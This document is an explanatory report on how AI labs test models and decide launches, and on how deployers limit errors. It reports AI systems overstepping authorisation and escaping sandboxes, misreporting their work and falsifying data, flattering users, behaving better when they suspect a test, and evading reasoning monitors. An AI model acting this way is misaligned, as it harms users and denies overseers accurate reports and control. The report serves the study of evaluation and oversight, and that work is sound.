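A law firm that always supplies the documents may care little whether a model remembers a Privy Council case. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, tests work from supplied documents on 120 private tasks. One language model lists statements in the finished work that contradict the documents, attribute invented content to them or have no basis in them. A second model reviews these findings and discards the weak ones. If a single material hallucination remains, the task scores zero. The check does not cover citations to case law or statutes, so work that passes could still cite a case that does not exist.

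OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed this test at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra also guesses on 59% of the questions it cannot answer from memory. These results are compatible, because a model that guesses without sources may still use them accurately when it has them. But the pass rate does not measure faithfulness directly, because a task also fails if the work misses any one of its 44 to 90 other criteria. Astra may therefore have done better for reasons unrelated to hallucination.

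Developers can also check a model's answers to a sample of prompts from real use. For its GPT-5 system card (August 2025), OpenAI took prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and had a language model with web access look for factual errors in the answers. GPT-5 with reasoning made at least one major error in 4.8% of its responses, compared with 22% for its predecessor, o3. These rates are more relevant to a deployer than scores on deliberately hard questions, but they are less certain because nobody prepared the right answers in advance. Human reviewers agreed with the grading model on only 75% of the claims they checked, though OpenAI found on inspection that the model was often right where they disagreed.

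Different tests are needed to show whether a model reports its own work honestly. OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and checked whether the models noticed. The older o3 confidently described the missing images in 86.7% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 9%. In a sample of real traffic, OpenAI judged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's to be deceptive, for instance because the model claimed to have done something it had not. A test designed to provoke a failure can show that a model is prone to it and whether the next version is better, but not how often users will encounter it.

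By 2026, these tests also covered agents' actions. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The difference is too large to dismiss, but the 0% result needs more careful interpretation.

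### Why finding no failures proves little about rare ones

Suppose that a model fails in a share r of conversations. If the tests are independent of each other, the chance that n of them show no failure is (1 − r)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, a tester solves

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 0.03%. At that rate, a product that handles 100 million conversations would fail in about 30,000 of them.

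The figure is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower or zero. A company that wants to rule out more than one failure in a million conversations would need about 3 million tests with no failures. By the same rule, a reported failure rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% if it comes from 100 trials, and up to about 0.3% if it comes from 1,000.

Tests will also usually miss a rare failure. If a model makes a particular error once in 100,000 conversations, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will not reveal it. The same model would make the error about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations. This hardly matters if the error is a wrong film title, but it might if the error is bad advice in a medical emergency, so a company cannot judge how serious a failure is from its rate alone.

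The calculation assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles, and 10,000 tests with no detected failures are consistent with up to 60,000 failures in 100 million conversations. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. A hundred rewordings of the same question will tend to succeed or fail together, so 10,000 tests built from 100 templates may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests.

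Tests before release cannot be a random sample of real use, since nobody has used the new model yet, but predictions based on those tests depend mainly on assuming that they are. Prompts from an older model's users are a reasonable substitute for ordinary questions, but a poor guide to what people will try once a model can do something new, such as run for hours with access to a company's files.

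### Tests that differ from use

A test measures a model together with the software around it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle-like games, when it ran in OpenAI's own software, but 62.7% in the benchmark's standard software. ARC-AGI-3 tests ability, but safety results can also depend on the setup. Even a deployer that only picks a lower effort setting is using a slightly different system from the one the developer tested.

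Developers can also improve a test score without improving the product by the same amount. Müller and colleagues observe that a fixed set of prompts never matches what a particular user will type, and that developers can optimise for those prompts directly. In his commentary *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He found that most user feedback on the model was negative despite its strong results. This is one writer's reading of other people's impressions, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said at the launch that the company had more work to do to make the new models pleasant to work with. Some of these problems show up only in A/B tests with real users or when experts try the model by hand.

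### When a model suspects a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in use. Its training data include descriptions of AI tests, and test scenarios often contain clues that they are tests, such as an implausibly convenient password or a company with no history. If the model responds to these clues by behaving well, its behaviour in the test may be better than its behaviour in use.

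Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In one test, Anthropic placed models in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

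The fall from 39% is a large improvement, but the gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is probably meaningless. Even with 1,000 scenarios per model, chance alone would often produce a difference several times as big. Neither figure estimates how often the model would do this in a customer's systems, where the barriers should be stronger and the opportunities fewer.

Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw the same tendency in a pre-release version. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

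A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share s of the scenarios and never misbehaves when it does, but misbehaves at a rate f when it suspects nothing. The tester then observes

observed rate = (1 − s) × f

With an observed rate of 3.1%, f is 6.2% if the model is suspicious in half the scenarios and 31% if it is suspicious in nine out of ten.

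These are worst cases. A model that mentions the possibility of a test has not necessarily concluded that it is in one, and it may behave just as well when it suspects nothing. If suspicion does not affect its behaviour, the observed 3.1% needs no correction. Evaluators cannot tell from the test result alone whether suspicion affected the model's behaviour. Counting how often a model voices suspicion is not enough either, because a model might act on a suspicion it never states.

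Tests could also make a model look less careful than it would be with a customer. A model that mistakes a real system for part of a test may take less care because it expects no real damage. This mistake could cause harm even before release, since test environments are not always as closed as their builders intend. Engadget cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from September 2026 that Gemini models got out of their test environment and hacked three companies.

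More realistic tests help, and prompts from real conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented prompts do. A developer can replay thousands of ordinary requests for recipes or code, but realism is hardest to achieve where it matters most, because the developer cannot safely give an untested model a real company's credentials to see whether it misuses them.

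## How a laboratory decides to launch, hold back or withdraw a model

Laboratories seldom describe publicly how they turn test results into a decision. OpenAI published one of the fuller accounts in May 2025 to explain a launch that had gone wrong.

### The review OpenAI described in 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check that each new version of a ChatGPT model went through. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions to measure skills such as maths and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. OpenAI used the scores as a stand-in for how useful people would find the model. In "vibe checks", experienced staff spent a lot of time talking to each candidate to find problems that automated tests miss, relying partly on their own taste. Safety evaluations tested whether the candidate met a minimum standard. A promising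 candidate then went to a small number of users in an A/B test, while the rest kept the old version. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

OpenAI also tested whether models that might be at the frontier could help cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. People inside and outside the company tried to break these models' safeguards.

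OpenAI's launch-blocking tests were safety evaluations, and most of them concerned direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It was extending its tests of hallucination and deception, but had used these "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". Reviewers could see from the results if a new version hallucinated more than the last one, but that alone would not normally block a launch.

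A company can reject any model that explains how to make a nerve agent, but every model hallucinates, so for hallucination it would have to choose an acceptable rate and a test to measure it. Tests of accuracy and of hallucination can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Off-target behaviour is harder still to set a limit for, because somebody has to think of the behaviour before anyone can measure it. The review therefore left both kinds of failure largely to judgement.

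### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. The April 2025 update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but in OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

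Two changes to a model's training reward can each be harmless alone but favour flattery together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 1. If the ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the honest answer scores 1 − 0.5w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.4w, so the honest answer wins as long as w is below about 0.44. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and the two changes each raise it by 0.15. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, so a developer who tests them one at a time would approve both. Together they raise w to 0.5, and the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75.

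The combined update generally did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had no launch test for it and had not explicitly flagged it to the expert testers. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back on these impressions alone, but decided to launch because users had responded well.

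The rollout of the new version of GPT‑4o began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

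The company could act this quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the older version. Changing the system prompt is quicker than a rollback but leaves the new model in place. A rollback removes the new model, along with any real improvements from the same update.

### Why the good results outweighed the warning

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and said that its testers had noticed something its measurements had not shown. One problem was that the A/B test was not independent of the model's training, since both relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to win it in the test too, whether or not its answers are good.

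A second made-up example shows how little a good A/B result can reveal about sycophancy. Suppose reviewers start with a 10% suspicion that an update is badly sycophantic. If sycophantic and sound updates do equally well with users, a good A/B result leaves that suspicion at 10%. Now suppose expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 15% of sound ones. If they feel uneasy about this one, the suspicion rises to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.135), or about 31%. The update is still probably sound, which helps explain why sensible people might launch it, but a 31% chance of giving hundreds of millions of people a badly sycophantic model would be a good reason to wait a week.

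The testers' warning was also easy to overrule, because they could offer only a feeling and no score measured what bothered them, whereas the A/B test produced figures. The test also recorded ratings before any regret could set in, and a user who has just been told that a rash plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company had also expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it proactively and probably saw less need for caution.

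The testers' judgment looks better in hindsight than it did on the evidence available at the time. People whose job is to look for oddities will find some in most models, and OpenAI's account does not include how often these testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they object to half of all sound updates, a company that always listens to them will hold back half of its sound updates.

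OpenAI promised to change how it reviews models before launch. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block one. It committed to block a launch based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

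### GPT-6.1 Astra and the problem of persistence

The best-known later case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not do so, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, mentioned the model's failures on authorisation and honest reporting, but also said it was less lazy than before.

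Mother Jones explained that "laziness" here means taking a shortcut to an easy answer instead of doing a thorough job. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that in testing the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task "hits friction", in an interview quoted in Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). Suppose an agent runs into an obstacle in 200 of its tasks. In 150 of them there is a workaround the user would accept, and in the other 50 every workaround exceeds what the user allowed. An agent that always stops leaves 150 tasks unfinished that it could have completed acceptably, while one that always continues oversteps 50 times. If training only makes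 the agent more or less persistent, reducing one kind of error increases the other, much as pushing a model to abstain also makes it withhold some good answers.

An agent that is better at telling the two situations apart can improve on both counts, so the trade-off is not inevitable. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have managed something like this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which agents doing office work met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, although Astra was the more capable model. In other simulated office work, where every task could be completed safely, the share of runs with a harmful side effect, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. Sol also misrepresented what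 it had done in coding tasks four times as often as Astra, and failed to mention that its search tool was broken ten times as often.

Jain told the *Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed on both scope and honesty. The news reports give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes OpenAI's plan to keep the base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the deceptive behaviour, and train the model further with rewards for correct behaviour. The plan makes economic sense if the fault came from post-training, because OpenAI would not have to repeat the expensive pretraining. The risk is that the bad behaviour survives outside the standard tests, as Dubiński and colleagues found it can in retrained models.

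Reuters wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release, whereas NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. Both descriptions are defensible, since the version never came out but its base model was to be used in later versions.

The timing makes OpenAI's motives hard to read, because the company had reasons beyond the test results to hold back a doubtful model. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and it had since disclosed other intrusions. On 20 September, a research model in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more, according to Mint. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models. The research model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI announced the cancellation one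 day before its president was due at a White House meeting on AI, and while Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from developing new models without independent oversight.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra met the bar

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, fifty days after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had by then resumed training its most capable systems, with their internet access cut off.

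The next day OpenAI described its current review process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now moves through three stages: research in sealed-off environments, practical work by OpenAI's own employees, and public release. It needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards.

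The account of the 2025 GPT-4o review described a decision just before launch. But by September 2026, according to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI required models to pass some alignment tests even before internal use. An agent with access to a company's code can do damage there before any customer sees it.

OpenAI's published material on GPT-6.2 Astra only partly explains how the model passed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the kinds of failure the company tested for, including getting round restrictions, taking destructive actions, carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents, and misleading users about obstacles that stopped the work. The first and last closely match the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", which, judging by its name, also covers dishonesty about obstacles.

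According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scores about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores amount to losing ground, because stronger models face harder situations and make the tests less trustworthy.

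OpenAI released a model that had declined on at least one measure of honest reporting, although problems in that area had contributed to the cancellation of its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI therefore does not require a new model to do at least as well as the last one on every test. Perhaps the decline was small, or OpenAI thought that monitoring would catch the worst cases. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests, readers cannot tell how much better the released model was.

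OpenAI says it bases launch decisions on much more than scores from fixed tests. It replays real conversations with the new model, monitors what the model does for employees, and uses other AI agents to try to provoke misbehaviour. Those agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Fixed tests can also unexpectedly understate how well a model behaves in real use. In one of the company's studies, models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the scores are more useful for comparing two models than for predicting how often either will fail.

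### Why formal risk frameworks seldom settle the matter

Large developers also publish frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. OpenAI has two. The older, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets thresholds called High and Critical for dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the older document as still the foundation of its approach.

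The newer framework covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. Its four categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

Ordinary hallucinations do not fit this definition well, even when they are expensive in total. If a chatbot misstates a tax rule to two million people and each loses $600, the losses come to $1.2 billion, but they arise in separate conversations and probably would not count as a single incident. Sycophancy looks closer to harmful manipulation, but that category is aimed at risks like influence operations and election interference. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better for these risks than testing beforehand.

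Scope failures are the closest to what the framework covers. Loss of control includes the inability to reliably direct a model, and an agent that deletes the wrong virtual machines is a small example of that. However, the framework sorts models into tiers mainly by their capabilities, such as working alone for long periods or evading detection, rather than by their tendencies, which were the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also calls most of these tiers exploratory and expects they may change substantially.

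When a model crosses a threshold, the laboratory usually adds safeguards. If the remaining risk is still above the acceptable level, the framework bars deployment until further measures reduce it. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the company released it with stronger protections. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it released at the High level for AI self-improvement. By contrast, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model went about its tasks.

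The frameworks still affect these decisions indirectly. An agent that ignores a permission error is a nuisance if it can barely write a script, but a serious danger if it can find unknown security holes by itself. The more capable a model is assessed to be, therefore, the better it ought to behave. OpenAI may also be linking its assessments of capability and behaviour more closely. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that the company thought its Preparedness Framework had to change, with core alignment techniques applied at more stages of training. Such precautions cost money, and the company estimates that monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

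### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic and Google have frontier policies of the same general type. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-evaluation organisation METR, describes what such policies share, while stressing that each is distinct. Companies state when they would halt development for lack of adequate protections against a dangerous capability. They also describe when they will test models, how they will avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, and who will hold them to account. Commitments about dangerous capabilities give customers no limit on how often a model may invent facts or exceed its instructions.

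Anthropic publishes measurements of behaviour, and it rated the overall risk of Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. The rating shows how the company judged the model it released, but not which result would have stopped the release. The widely reported hallucination figures for Google's Gemini 4 models come from an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, and a good score on an outside firm's test is not a release criterion either. OpenAI's promise of May 2025 is more specific in that it names hallucination and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, but it sets no numerical limit, so OpenAI can keep the promise and still launch a model that guesses a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra was released with a hallucination rate of 59% on AA-Omniscience.

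### How much two cases can show

In 2025 OpenAI launched a model despite doubts about its behaviour, but in 2026 it held back its top model because of how the model behaved. This is evidence that the company's approach to launches has changed. Holding the model back had a commercial cost, since it was the company's top model and the developer conference was soon to follow.

The two cases are only partly comparable, because the tests were favourable in 2025, when only the testers' impressions were negative, but unfavourable in 2026. The GPT-6.1 Astra case therefore did not test the hardest part of OpenAI's promise, which was to block a launch because of testers' impressions even when the figures looked good. Nor was the case about hallucination in the ordinary sense of false statements about the world, although a model's false report of its own work is closely related.

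The cause of the change is uncertain too. OpenAI may have learned from GPT-4o, but it had also just been through the Hugging Face incident and was under political pressure. A mistaken update to a chatbot's personality and an agent that oversteps its permissions are also different problems, which the company might have treated differently in any year. The total number of such decisions is also unknown, because the public hears of a cancelled model only if the company announces it or somebody tells a journalist, and does not hear of the models that passed despite a tester's objection.

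OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before the cancellation. Its own tests showed large improvements in how well the model respected restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated security challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs with no explicit rule about the internet, the model carried out malicious actions such as attacks on open-source software suppliers. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet use, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Mint reports that the institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely to make such attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model despite the institute's findings and published the main ones in its system card.

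That decision may have been right. The attacks took place in a simulation, and the model often considered that possibility, so it might have behaved differently with real targets. But mostly good results had again outweighed an awkward one.

### What outsiders cannot check

Most of the evidence about these models comes from their maker, and it can change after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had altered several benchmark figures for GPT-6 Astra within about a day of announcing the model. The company later corrected the model's scores on a health test, which it had run with the wrong settings. A customer who compared models on launch day may therefore have used figures that the company has since changed.

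Outside evaluators see more than the public does, though often only briefly. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, however, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in about half of the samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, according to the system card. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that a model only pretending to be aligned could pass many of OpenAI's published tests. The same is true of almost any behavioural test, so the argument is more a reason for doubt than evidence against this model.

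In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements giving Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire longer access to its models, which they will study from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their access may include training data, source code and conversations with researchers. Apollo will have six people there for four months, Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

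Under the terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, even when that material is evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

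Apollo studies whether models could secretly act against their developers, which is a different question from whether a chatbot invents too many facts to be released. Transluce's task is the closest to ordinary launch review. It will examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training and look for gaps, such as the lack of a sycophancy test in April 2025.

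## How deployers limit what a model can get wrong

A company that builds a product on someone else's model chooses which questions the model may answer, which documents it works from and who checks the results, though it usually has no part in the developer's launch review. Whether a control is worth having depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose that a correct answer is worth B to the deployer, an uncaught error costs L, and declining to answer costs nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, an answer is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only when

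p > L/(B + L)

The rule is a confidence target expressed in money, with a penalty of L/B for each mistake. If a correct answer earns $2 (B) and a mistake loses $50 (L), the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 50/52, or about 96%. A model that is right 95% of the time would lose an average of $0.60 per answer, because it would earn 0.95 × $2 = $1.90 and lose 0.05 × $50 = $2.50.

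Review can change this. If it costs c per answer and catches a share d of the errors, each answer is worth

pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

A reviewer who costs $0.50 per answer and catches 90% of the errors cuts the expected loss per answer from $2.50 to $0.25. The deployer then gains $1.90 − $0.25 − $0.50 = $1.15 per answer.

If the reviewer becomes less alert and catches fewer than 44% of the errors, the service loses money again. Review also becomes less useful as the model improves. At 99% accuracy, an answer is worth $1.48 without review and $1.43 with it, so a deployer that considered only these figures would drop the reviewer.

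### What the sums leave out

Declining to answer usually costs the deployer money. If a customer who gets no answer phones a call centre, and the call costs $5, the accuracy threshold for answering falls to 45/52, or about 87%, so the model with 95% accuracy is worth using even without review.

L covers only the deployer's losses, which is a more serious omission. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, describes a chatbot that New York City launched in October 2023. Its answers conflicted with the city's own policies on basic topics and could have led people to break the law or miss out on their rights. Those people would have suffered most of the harm, so a city that counted only its own losses would have let the chatbot answer too often.

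The rule also uses averages, which don't show whether errors occur together. If each of 10,000 answers has a 5% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the deployer can expect about 500 errors and will seldom see more than 560. But if a model gets the refund policy wrong, it gives the same wrong answer to every customer who asks about it. The average error rate across many such products may be no higher, but one firm may have to pay for thousands of errors in a week.

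Clustered errors also make combinations of controls less effective. Stanley and Lettie compare controls to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. They identify six points where a deployer can add a control, from checking the user's question to deciding how the answer appears on screen. If three controls each miss half of the errors, and their misses are unrelated, one error in eight reaches the user. That rises to half of all errors if the three controls miss the same ones.

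### Retrieval from trusted documents

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages. Stanley and Lettie note that the search becomes less likely to find every relevant document as the collection grows, and that the model may misstate the documents it does receive.

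Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are the largest public example. Google extended them to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and within weeks users were sharing strange ones. One repeated satire about eating rocks, and another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

Google explained in *AI Overviews*, its statement about the errors, that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Little serious writing existed on the subject, but a geological software company had republished a satirical piece, and the overview linked to it. The suggestion to put glue on pizza came from a discussion forum. Google added that many other shared screenshots were fake, and that overviews generally don't "hallucinate" because they draw on top web results. That defence depends partly on how hallucination is defined, since a model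 that faithfully repeats a joke can give its reader bad advice without contradicting its source.

Google had tested the feature with typical queries, on a share of live traffic and with people trying to break it, but these tests had not prepared it for the odd questions of millions of users. Google then made more than a dozen technical changes, which included improving its detection of nonsensical queries, limiting the use of satire and forum posts, and showing fewer overviews on subjects where they had not helped. It also reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it does not measure how often overviews were wrong.

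Google also aimed not to show overviews for breaking news, but this limit has not always held. In July 2026 The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, asked Google for an update on a World Cup match that Egypt was leading 2–1. The overview listed Egypt as the winner before the match had ended, and Argentina then equalised.

### What Oumi measured

Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested the overviews at the request of *The New York Times*, which published the results in April 2026. Its software entered the SimpleQA questions into Google, took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text and collected the passages the overview cited. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether the overview answered correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each claim.

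The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports two rounds of 4,326 searches. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and 91% of the time in February 2026, when Gemini 3 did. In Kalai and colleagues' test of the two-answer safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro had answered 71% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, presumably from memory. Retrieval therefore seems to help a great deal, although Google may have used a weaker version of Gemini 3 in its search engine.

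Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own fact-checked version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two versions. This largely answers the complaint about errors, but not the one about untypical questions. SimpleQA's makers chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so Google's error rate on everyday searches is probably below 9%.

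TechSpot repeated an estimate that users could see more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. That number comes from dividing 5 trillion searches a year by the hours in a year and taking a tenth. It assumes every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions. The true figure must be lower, though it could still be in the millions. The study also had no comparison group, so it does not show whether people would have found better answers by reading the search results themselves.

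### Required citations

A deployer can require the model to cite a source for each claim, so that a reader can check it. The Oumi study suggests this is a weaker safeguard than it looks. With Gemini 2, the cited pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers. With Gemini 3, that share rose to 56%, even though more of the answers were correct. Only 39% of all Gemini 3's answers were both correct and fully supported.

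These figures may overstate the problem. Oumi could not see what text Google had given Gemini, so it assumed that Gemini had only the cited passages and each page's title and address. If Gemini had read the rest of the page, a claim that looked unsupported might have had support elsewhere on it. HallOumi++ also makes mistakes, and Oumi checked only a small sample of its judgements by hand. But none of these doubts obviously explains why support got worse between the two rounds.

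Some of the errors occurred even though the citation was right. Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but still claimed in its overview that there was no record of his induction. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found a suitable tourism site but named the wrong river. A reader who opened either page could have corrected the answer.

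Many readers will not open the source page. Even Ortiz (2026), a reporter who covers AI, admits in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* to usually trusting whatever the overview says. This is one person's habit, but an overview is useful because it saves readers a click, and they lose that benefit if they check the answer against the source.

### Short lists of answers and actions

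A deployer can also limit which replies the model writes. Older chatbots matched each question to one of a set of approved replies. Stanley and Lettie recommend using approved replies for high-stakes questions and letting the model answer the rest. A bank might let the model explain what a mortgage is but use fixed text for the deadline to cancel one, so that the model cannot invent a deadline.

The method fails when the software does not recognise a high-stakes question, or when the approved text is out of date. An approved answer can also be wrong for the person asking.

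Lists of permitted actions similarly limit how bad an error can be. An agent that can only read a calendar cannot delete it. But the list has to cover amounts as well as kinds of action. The National reports that an automated drive-through at McDonald's charged a customer for 260 orders of Chicken McNuggets in 2024. Chicken McNuggets were on the menu, so a list of permitted items would not have stopped the order, but a limit on quantity would have.

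### Automatic checks

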